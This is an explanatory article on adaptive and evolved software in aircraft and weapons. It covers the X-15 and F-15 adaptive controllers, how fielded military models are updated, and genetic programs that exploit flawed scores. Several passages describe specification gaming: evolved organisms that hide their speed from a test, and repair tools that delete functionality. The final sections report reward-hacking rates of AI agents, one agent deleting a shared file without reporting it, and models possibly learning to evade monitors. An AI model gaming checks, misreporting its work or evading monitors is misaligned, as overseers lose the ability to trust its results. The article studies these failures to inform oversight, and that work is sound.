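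Other results are more favourable. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods under 75 conditions (15 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity). On average, adaptation raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. The gain was largest at the highest severity, where the frozen model got 56% right and the best adaptive method got 81%. Each method did worse than the frozen model in 6 or 7 of the conditions, mostly mild ones in which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. None of the methods collapsed over a continuous run of 256 batches.

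The two studies used different methods and images, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that learning during use helps most when the frozen model is failing badly, and that a short test can't show whether the benefit will last.

One remedy is to return the model to its original parameters from time to time. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that existing methods often reset at the wrong moment and throw away useful learning. A fixed teacher has a different weakness, since it is only as good as the original model. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the frozen original model was correct about 1.3% of the time on one very hard stream of images, so methods that kept pulling the learner back towards it were relying on a model that no longer worked. That paper's solution is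 to weaken the pull when the frozen model's confidence is low, but this doesn't help if the frozen model is confidently wrong.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

Aircraft engineers encountered the dangers of self-adjusting systems long before modern machine learning. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that NASA and the U.S. Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Control surfaces have less effect in thin air, so they have to move further to turn the aircraft by the same amount. On two of the three aircraft, pilots chose the gain, which is how strongly the surfaces respond to a command. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96 that adjusted the gain automatically during flight. The MH-96 tuned a few numbers by a fixed rule and was much simpler than a neural network.

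On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in one of the experiments began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight and went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 started swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

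Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, so adaptation didn't start it. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear. But the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control. He was supposed to do so, but he had an extremely high workload and apparently forgot.

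A NASA report quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that could work well under the conditions its designers had assumed but fail outside them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) states that, as of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Research on adaptive control declined after the crash, but NASA later returned to it. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive control system chosen for the agency's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, borrows concepts from the X-15's.

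### NASA's F-15 flights

In early 2006 NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 whose neural networks learned in flight. The aim was to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft without first having to identify the damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the design. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal aircraft, and the networks learned to correct the remaining error. They had 23 adjustable parameters, called weights, and 80 times a second the learning rule changed them roughly as follows:

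change in weight = −gain × error × input × time step

Another term pulled the weights back towards zero. This has the same form as the update rule above, with the gain and the time step together acting as the step size.

The designers added several safeguards. The networks had a dead zone, which meant they didn't adapt to trivial errors below a threshold. Each weight had a maximum size, and a separate processor contained limits and safety monitors. A mathematical proof showed that the errors and weights would stay bounded.

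To imitate damage, the engineers locked the left half of the horizontal tail in place. Pulling the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force and also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in formation behind another aircraft, with the left half locked in one of three positions. Without learning, the test aircraft handled almost identically in all three.

With learning, the response in pitch generally improved, and one pilot said that the aircraft felt more like an undamaged one. In two of his three tests, the other pilot ran into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and each correction makes the swing worse. The weights had settled at different values in different flights, so the same aircraft with much the same damage handled differently depending on how it had been flown. Aircraft in a fleet could diverge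 from one another in the same way.

Because there were so few weights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could find out what had gone wrong by putting the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. One weight in the pitch network was causing most of the odd behaviour in roll, and a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected it. But the roll errors during the oscillation were all smaller than the dead zone, which was there to prevent too much learning, so the roll network did not learn the correction that the pilot needed.

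Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found another cause. One of the network's inputs was the conventional controller's output, which was calculated from the error. That input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight on the input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of four or five computing cycles, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, left some error whenever the pilot moved the stick. The weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated, which created more error and made the weight grow faster. The proof had ruled out unlimited growth, but a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

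The team removed that input, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, simplified the dead zones and made unused weights shrink over time. Pilots then rated the aircraft in formation flight with the tail locked, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average was 4 without learning, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to be sure, but measured errors in roll and pitch also fell. Learning in use could evidently help, after engineers had flown a version that made things worse and worked out why.

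In a separate summary of the F-15 project, Bosworth noted that the networks had generally behaved as predicted and that the pilot's adaptation had interacted with the system's. The pilot, like the system, learns how a damaged aircraft handles, and that knowledge goes out of date if the aircraft is changing at the same time.

### How armed forces update fielded models

Public descriptions of fielded weapons suggest that their models stay fixed until people retrain and replace them. There is no good public evidence that any fielded weapon learns to recognise targets while in use.

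Ukraine provides the most detailed account. In June 2026, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, described a secure platform where companies train, fine-tune and validate models on data from the war. The data include visual and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. Another platform offers millions of labelled frames from combat sorties. The ministry also says dozens of AI systems are in use at the front, for tasks such as guiding drones and finding concealed equipment. All the learning it describes takes place on the platforms, before the models go to the front.

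The companies often release new versions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that the models on cheap drones are small enough for developers to retrain and upgrade quickly as conditions change. DroneXL (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants Ukraine to outperform Russia "in every technological cycle". Outside companies can train models on the data, which stay under the ministry's control.

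Accounts of individual weapons are consistent with this. Ukraine's Hornet drones can fly more than 100 miles to a rough target area, then find and track targets by themselves. According to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), developers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as software that compares camera images with previously uploaded examples. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, noted in June 2025 that machine learning is easier to put on drones when developers train it for specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power.

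This pattern probably has practical reasons besides caution. A drone that explodes on its target has little time to learn anything, its chip may be too weak for training, and nobody is on board to label what the camera records. It makes more sense to send the footage back and train the next version on it.

The United States seems to follow the same approach, although there is less public information about its update cycles. The Pentagon's requirement for rapid reprogramming on new data, for instance, assumes that people make the change. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that a company called Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine to train models for drones, which is again training in advance.

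How fast these cycles should run is still under discussion. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by two U.S. Army lawyers, recounts a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise the tanks, and the software needs an update. The article argues that forces should be able to make such updates "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months".

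Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude, but some simpler adaptation certainly exists. Many radars set their detection threshold relative to the surrounding noise. Burken and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on flight tests of an adaptive autopilot for precision-guided munitions. Unlike such an autopilot, which changes how a munition steers, a target recogniser that learned in use could change what the munition attacks.

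### Who may change a fielded model

A frozen model changes only when someone replaces it, and the replacement may come from a private supplier. This became an issue in court in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government raised the possibility at a hearing that the software contained restrictions it didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

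On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the possibility that heavily restricted models might shut down during an operation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

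The dispute was about what a supplier might do to a model, not about learning in use. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter technology can be a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Much the same reasoning applies to anything else that can change a fielded system without the military's approval, including a learning algorithm. But a supplier, unlike an algorithm, can sign a contract not to make changes without permission and be taken to court for breaking it.

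### The case for learning in use

The best argument for learning in use is that conditions change after a model is frozen. A model that was accurate in testing may fail when the enemy repaints its vehicles or the weather changes, and the photograph experiments show how far accuracy can fall. Its parameters would still be those that testers approved, but the error rate in their report would no longer be right. A supporter of learning in use can fairly say that people lose control of a frozen system like this too.

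Retraining by people counters much of this argument, because it also adjusts the model to new conditions, and people can label the new data and test the new version before anybody relies on it. The choice then depends largely on whether people can retrain the model as fast as conditions change. When part of an F-15's tail jams, the pilot needs help within seconds, and no team on the ground could supply a new model in time. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks has a similar problem on a longer timescale, but a drone that returns to base every evening usually doesn't.

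Enemy deception is a doubtful reason for letting target recognisers learn in use. Suppose the recogniser in the tyre scenario had been learning from its own answers. It would have classified the disguised tanks as something else, then adjusted its parameters to become more confident in that answer. A fixed teacher would have made the same mistake. Correcting it requires outside information, such as labels from a person who looks at the pictures and recognises the tanks. The F-15's networks had such information because the aircraft's sensors measured how it responded to each command. A target recogniser rarely gets a comparable signal, and may get one only after the strike.

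## How genetic algorithms write programs, and why the results surprise their designers

A genetic algorithm can produce a program itself, while learning in use changes the numbers inside a program that people wrote. The algorithm generates many candidate programs, scores them, and makes the next batch by copying, combining and randomly altering those with the best scores. The designer writes the scoring rule, which researchers call the fitness function, but doesn't specify how to solve the problem. The fitness function is one form of adaptation criterion, the measure that a learning or searching system uses to decide which changes to keep. If it doesn't quite capture what people want, the search can produce a program that scores well but does something else.

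### The loop

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a complete run of a genetic algorithm. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. He used a reconfigurable chip whose memory bits determine what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to.

- Representation: Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's cells. The first 50 strings were random.
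- Scoring: A computer loaded a string onto the chip, fed in ten half-second bursts of the two signals in random order, and measured how far apart the average output voltages were.
- Selection: The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm picked parents for the other 49 by rank, so that the top string could expect twice as many offspring as one in the middle.
- Crossover: With a probability of 0.7, the algorithm cut two parents at the same random point and joined the front of one to the back of the other.
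- Mutation: The algorithm then flipped a few bits at random, 2.7 per string on average.
- Repetition: The new generation went back to the scoring step. Thompson ran 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per candidate.

With eight bits instead of 1,800, crossing 11110000 with 00111100 after the third bit gives 11111100. A mutation of the last bit turns this into 11111101.

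None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best of them produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one signal and a steady 0 for the other, with no visible errors. The run took none of Thompson's time, and he worked on a different project while it continued.

The score took work to design. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed, and Thompson concluded that a score must reward even very small improvements. In his later score, a quirk in the measurement gave a little credit to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search never got past them until he calibrated the score.

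### Programs as trees

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. As *TinyverseGP* (2025) explains, it traditionally represents a program as a parse tree, a branching diagram in which each operation has its inputs beneath it. Take two candidate rules for reporting a drone, written here on one line each:

A: AND(speed > 12, flapping < 0.3)

B: OR(height > 500, AND(speed > 30, echo > 5))

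Subtree crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. If "flapping < 0.3" in A changes places with "height > 500" in B, A becomes

AND(speed > 12, height > 500)

which reports anything fast and high up, including geese. Subtree mutation replaces a branch with a random one. It might turn "speed > 12" into "speed > flapping", which compares metres per second with a scale from 0 to 1. This makes no sense, but the program still runs. Most such changes make a program worse, and selection weeds them out. Now and then one raises the score.

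Every candidate in Thompson's experiment had 1,800 bits. Candidates in genetic programming have no fixed size, as *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) points out, so a program's structure evolves along with its behaviour. This matters for human supervision because a designer who starts a run doesn't know what calculation will come out of it, although the designer chooses the building blocks and can leave out dangerous ones. The engineers of NASA's learning F-15, by contrast, knew which calculation their 23 weights belonged to and could set a maximum for each.

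Robotics researchers often evolve behaviour trees, which a robot works through from the left until it reaches an action it can carry out. According to *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026), several studies found that evolved trees outperformed trees designed by hand, but the tests more often used video games than robots. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) lists newer ways of searching for programs, including some guided by a language model.

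### A score that rewards duplicates

Suppose a navy wants software that finds objects in radar data, and scores each candidate program by the number of detections it reports per hour. Three of the four candidates find six objects and report each object once, so they score 6. The fourth finds only four objects but reports each one five times, so it scores 20.

Under selection in proportion to score, a candidate's expected share of the next generation is its share of the total score. If p is the current share of repeating programs, then

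new share = 20p / (20p + 6(1 − p))

Leaving out crossover and mutation, this gives:

| Generation | Share that repeat reports | Average score | Average number of objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 53% | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 79% | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 93% | 19.0 | 4.1 |

A designer who watched only the average score would see it double in three generations, while the software got about a quarter worse at finding objects. None of the programs intends to deceive, and the repeating program may just lack a line that checks whether it has already reported an object.

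These are expected values, and the actual draw is random. With only four programs, there is a 5% chance that the repeating one leaves no copies in the first generation. In a population of thousands, chance matters much less. Selection by rank would slow the takeover, because it uses only the order of the scores and not the gap between 6 and 20, but it would still favour the repeating program.

Once people notice the problem, they can change the scoring to count each object only once. The repeating program then scores 4 against the honest programs' 6, and its share starts to fall. But the gap in scores is smaller than before, so the share takes nine generations to drop back below the original 25%. This assumes that some honest programs are left. In a small population they may have died out, and the share can't fall until a mutation produces one again.

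A program can also exploit the new score by reporting objects that don't exist, each at a different position. To prevent this, the designer has to deduct points for false alarms, which again requires labels showing what was really there.

### Searching before and after fielding

A designer can run the search in a laboratory, stop it, and field the best program. That program then stays fixed, so testers, lawyers and operators can treat it like any other. The word "evolution" sounds more alarming than it should in this case, because the program in the field is the one that people examined.

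Once a search has used a set of tests to score programs, passing those tests is no longer good evidence that a program works. Suppose 1 in 1,000 faulty programs would pass a test by luck. If a programmer writes a single program, a pass is reassuring. Thompson's search went through about 250,000 candidates. If nearly all the candidates in a search of that size were faulty, about 250 faulty ones would pass, and the search would select them. This arithmetic is rough because real candidates are related to each other, but testers still need tests that the search has never used.

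The search can also continue after the system enters service. This is self-modification, because the system changes its own program and not just the numbers in it. Each generation consists of new programs that nobody has examined, and their scores depend on what happens in the field. If the scoring has a loophole like the one for duplicate reports, the search may find it during a mission instead of in the laboratory.

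The clearest examples of evolutionary search in use come from games and training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes NERO, a video game whose robot characters evolved while people played. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to fix. *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation* (Harrison, Worden and colleagues, 2010) proposed genetic programming for military training at Lockheed Martin, because simulated enemies tend to do the same things at the same times. Trainers want some unpredictability in an enemy, and an absurd result wastes only a training exercise.

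Designers can also get some of the benefit by running the search before the system enters service. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers evolved a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. When the real robot was damaged, it tried gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that worked. Engineers could, in principle, test every gait beforehand, which they can't do for programs that don't exist yet. But these tests wouldn't tell them which gait the robot would choose after a given kind of damage.

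### Air combat in simulation

Military researchers have used genetic search for decades, mostly to find tactics. Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, used a learning classifier system, a collection of rules of the form "if the situation is X, do Y". The system strengthens rules that lead to good results, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. By testing rules in a digital simulation, the system found novel fighter manoeuvres at a high angle of attack, where the aircraft's nose points well away from its direction of flight. In a two-sided version, both aircraft developed rules. Each aircraft's score then depended on its opponent, so a high score only showed that the rules worked against that opponent.

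An earlier system called SAMUEL applied the genetic algorithm to whole plans instead of single rules. Its developers used it to evolve behaviour for simulated aircraft and underwater vehicles. They thought rules learned in a crude simulation might still be useful outside it.

The best-known example is ALPHA, which the company Psibernetix developed with the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe how it flies groups of unmanned fighters in a simulator. ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A missile 40 kilometres away might be 70% "far" and 30% "medium". If one rule rates the danger from a far missile at 10 and another rates the danger from a medium one at 50, a simple fuzzy controller blends them:

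0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22

ALPHA connects many small controllers of this type in a tree, with branches for tactics, firing, evasion and other tasks. It takes in more than 150 measurements. People laid out the tree and contributed lessons from fighter pilots, and a learning system called EVE tuned the rules, the formations and the boundaries of terms such as "far". EVE produced populations of ALPHAs, had each one fight in its own copy of the simulator, and built the next population from the results.

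The researchers gave the score more thought than the navy did in the example above. They considered rewarding kills and penalising losses and missed shots, but decided that a narrow escape should count for less than a safe win, so the score also deducted points continuously for danger to ALPHA's own aircraft. Ernest and Cohen say they designed it "to completely capture the meaning of good behavior". That is a bold claim for any score, and this one could not judge, for instance, how ALPHA behaved around ground targets or friendly aircraft it had to escort, because the missions contained neither.

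In the scenario the article analyses, four ALPHA aircraft fight two opponents that have longer-range missiles and the support of a radar plane. Gene Lee, a retired U.S. Air Force colonel and combat instructor, easily beat the program that the laboratory had used before. In repeated attempts against ALPHA, he scored no kills and it shot him down every time. This is impressive, but Lee was outnumbered, had helped to develop ALPHA's tactics, and is one of the article's co-authors. The article calls these findings preliminary and leaves formal results to later publications.

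ALPHA had trained against fixed programs, and Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that human pilots might behave strangely to confuse it. They built an interface so that people could fly against it and expose such weaknesses. ALPHA also makes some adjustments during a mission. For example, if the enemy keeps dodging its missiles, it changes the range at which it fires. ALPHA therefore learns during use, although its program stays fixed, and the researchers planned to add more such learning.

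DSIAC, a U.S. defence information centre, reported in *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) that ALPHA needed no more computing power than a $35 computer can provide, so computing power would not have kept it out of real aircraft. But Ernest and Cohen described it at the time as a simulation tool whose main purpose was to give pilots an opponent to train against.

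Recent work is also in simulation. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) evolved behaviour trees for a Red and a Blue force in a battle game. All the units on a side share one tree, and a side's score is the percentage of the other side's health that it destroys. One run of 20 generations, with 100,000 evaluations in each, produced a wide range of tactics on both sides. Much of the air-combat research has meanwhile moved to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer still has to write this reward, as with the score in a genetic algorithm. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach and cites Smith and Dike's work as a forerunner.

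There is no good public evidence that any armed force has put an evolved program in charge of a real weapon. The military results above show that genetic search can find effective tactics against simulated opponents, but not how such a program would behave outside the simulator. The best evidence on that comes from civilian research.

### Solutions that nobody intended

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about evolutionary searches that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Since they picked the most striking ones, the collection can't show how often such surprises occur. They believe the most common source is probably a mismatch between the score and what the designer intended.

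Changing the scoring doesn't always fix such a mismatch. The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve virtual creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures got a high score by being tall and standing still. He then scored them instead by how far their lowest block got from the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. This improved their jumping scores almost tenfold, although they still weren't jumping.

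In other cases the scoring was reasonable but the simulator had an error. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controls the pressure on the cable's two drums, and a good score required low forces on the aircraft and pilot. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. A real aircraft would have been subjected to the full force. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good, but if the error had been smaller, the solutions might have looked plausible.

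The same danger exists for tactics evolved in an air-combat simulator. If the simulator slightly underestimates how well a missile turns, the search will favour manoeuvres that dodge the simulated missile but not the real one. A programmer who doesn't know about the error could exploit it only by accident, but a search tries so many candidates that it is much more likely to find manoeuvres that do. It then keeps those manoeuvres because they score well.

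A case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria's research is worrying for anyone who relies on tests. He wanted to stop his digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

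Ofria changed the test so that its inputs resembled the normal ones. Organisms then evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that did so half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. These programs were far too simple to plan. The test removed every fast organism it could detect, so the only fast ones left were those it couldn't. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

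Limits on hardware can fail in the same way. Researchers evolving movements for a robot arm disabled its gripper and expected the arm to push a box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then closed on the box and held it. The researchers had assumed that only the motor could open the gripper.

Unexpected solutions are sometimes better than the ones designers had in mind. Two researchers evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting the process to produce a well-known design that steers smoothly. Many of the robots instead spun their way to the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked better at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. Rejecting every unexpected solution would have meant losing this better design. Other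 results are harder to classify. In a student tournament for a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to enlarge their boards to include the move. The player won under the rules, although the contest was not intended to test how programs handled memory.

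### A circuit that used its surroundings

Thompson's circuit did what he had asked, but in a surprising way. Digital designers use a chip's cells as on-off switches and add a clock to keep them in step. Thompson's chip had no clock, and its cells reacted in a few billionths of a second, while each cycle of the signals lasted up to a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

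To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. It did with all but 32 of the 100 cells fixed. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, and one was essential even though its output wasn't connected to anything. These cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which a circuit diagram doesn't show.

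So a reviewer with the complete design of this circuit could still have misunderstood it. They might reasonably have removed the cells that looked useless on paper, which would have broken the circuit.

Later retellings exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that occurred during the search and began to make errors at 23.5 and 43 degrees Celsius, outside that range. When he moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

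The circuit worked reliably under the conditions in which the search had scored it, but less reliably under others. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He conceded that nobody could test every combination. An armed force would face the same limit, and its enemies would have a reason to look for the untested combinations.

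### Repairs that delete the faulty part

GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming. It alters the program at random and scores each altered version by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe several odd results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and then every candidate got a perfect score. When a score limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

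Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually produced working programs in all these cases. A systematic study, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), was less encouraging. It re-examined a well-known result in which GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs used for testing. The patches had passed because some testing scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error.

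That left 18 defects with patches that passed properly written tests. GenProg's patches actually fixed only two of these defects. It had produced 110 patches in total, several for some defects, and 104 of them amounted to deleting functionality. Some patches removed useful features or opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly fixed three, slightly better than the genetic search.

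Suppose a fire-control program crashes whenever it receives a garbled reply from another aircraft's identification system. One test reproduces the crash, but no test includes a friendly aircraft, so deleting the whole identification check stops the crash and passes every test. A human programmer would know, even without such a test, that the check is there to protect friendly aircraft.

Qi and colleagues also added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced no patches. The better tests ruled out the wrong patches but did not help the search find correct ones. The correct patches may have required changes GenProg could not make, or the score may have given it little guidance. In most cases the faulty program already passed all the tests but one, so a partial repair scored no higher than no repair, much as in Thompson's failed early experiments.

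For human supervision, a search that finds nothing is much better than one that finds a bad program. But a designer who improves the tests may end up with no program, and is therefore tempted to leave them as they are.

### How often current AI agents cheat

Like the older GenProg, the AI agents of 2026 can score well without doing what their designers intended. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on an automatic check, training may teach a model to satisfy the check while leaving the actual work undone, which researchers call reward hacking.

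In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published tests of how often this happens. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

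The low rates show that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking. Gray Swan still thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independently of the others, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

The figures also depend heavily on the test. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its own benchmark, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 did best with 11%, the runner-up had 39%, and Grok had 78%. Neither test uses scenarios from military work, so neither gives an error rate for military users. But the results give those users a reason to ask for one, since the Pentagon's AI portal offers models from some of the same families.

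Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training may also teach models to evade their monitors. Ofria's organisms showed a primitive version of this problem. If a monitor's rating affects the score, training favours any behaviour the monitor rates as good, even when the rating is wrong.

### Whether people can read the result

Anyone who reads the repaired sorting program will see immediately that it returns an empty list. Reading a program can therefore reveal a loophole that its tests missed, but this safeguard is limited because evolved programs are not always easy to read.

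They tend to grow, however, without getting any better. Researchers call this bloat. Take this rule:

AND(speed > 12, OR(flapping < 0.3, AND(speed > 40, speed < 20)))

No object can be faster than 40 and slower than 20, so the last part is never true and the rule does the same as rule A above. The extra part does not lower the program's score. It may even help the program's descendants, because a random change to the useless part does not harm the rest. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors* notes that bloated programs are harder to read and edit, which defeats one of the main reasons for evolving programs.

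Useless code is also a risk if the search continues after the system is deployed. A mutation that changes the 20 to 60 would make the last part true for every object with a speed between 40 and 60, however strongly it flaps. A reviewer who had correctly ignored that part before the mutation would then be wrong about what the rule does.

Designers can deduct points for a program's length, but then, as with GenProg, deleting parts of a program can raise its score. At 0.02 points per element, a program with 40 elements and a score of 6 ends up with 5.2, and loses to one with 10 elements and a score of 5.5, which ends up with 5.3. The missing 30 elements may include a rule for a rare and dangerous situation, which added little to the score because the situation hardly ever came up in training.

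Supporters of evolved rules reply, with good reason, that the rules should be compared with neural networks. A person can follow a behaviour tree from one condition to the next, but nobody can read a tactic from a network's millions of parameters. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* calls such trees inherently interpretable. Ernest and Cohen make a similar case for ALPHA. They can translate its fuzzy rules into formal logic, and a program called a model checker can then establish whether the rules satisfy a given property from every possible starting condition, whereas an ordinary test covers only the conditions somebody tried.

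The checker can only examine properties that people have written down, which may still differ from what they meant. But a property such as "never fire while a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire" is often easier to write correctly than a score for good behaviour in general. If the program fails the check, the engineers find out before it flies.

The words in an evolved rule can also mislead. In ALPHA, people named the category "far", but the search could move its boundary. If training moved it from 40 kilometres to 15, a rule about far missiles would read the same but also cover closer missiles. A reviewer has to look up the numbers behind each word, which is a lot of work with more than 150 inputs.

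Even a program that people understand easily can be wrong. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which programmers maintained software with GenProg's patches as accurately as software with human-written ones, and with less effort. They suggest this was because most of the GenProg patches just deleted something. The programmers answered questions about maintaining the code, and there is no sign that any of them noticed that the patches were wrong.

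## Systems that rewrite their own code

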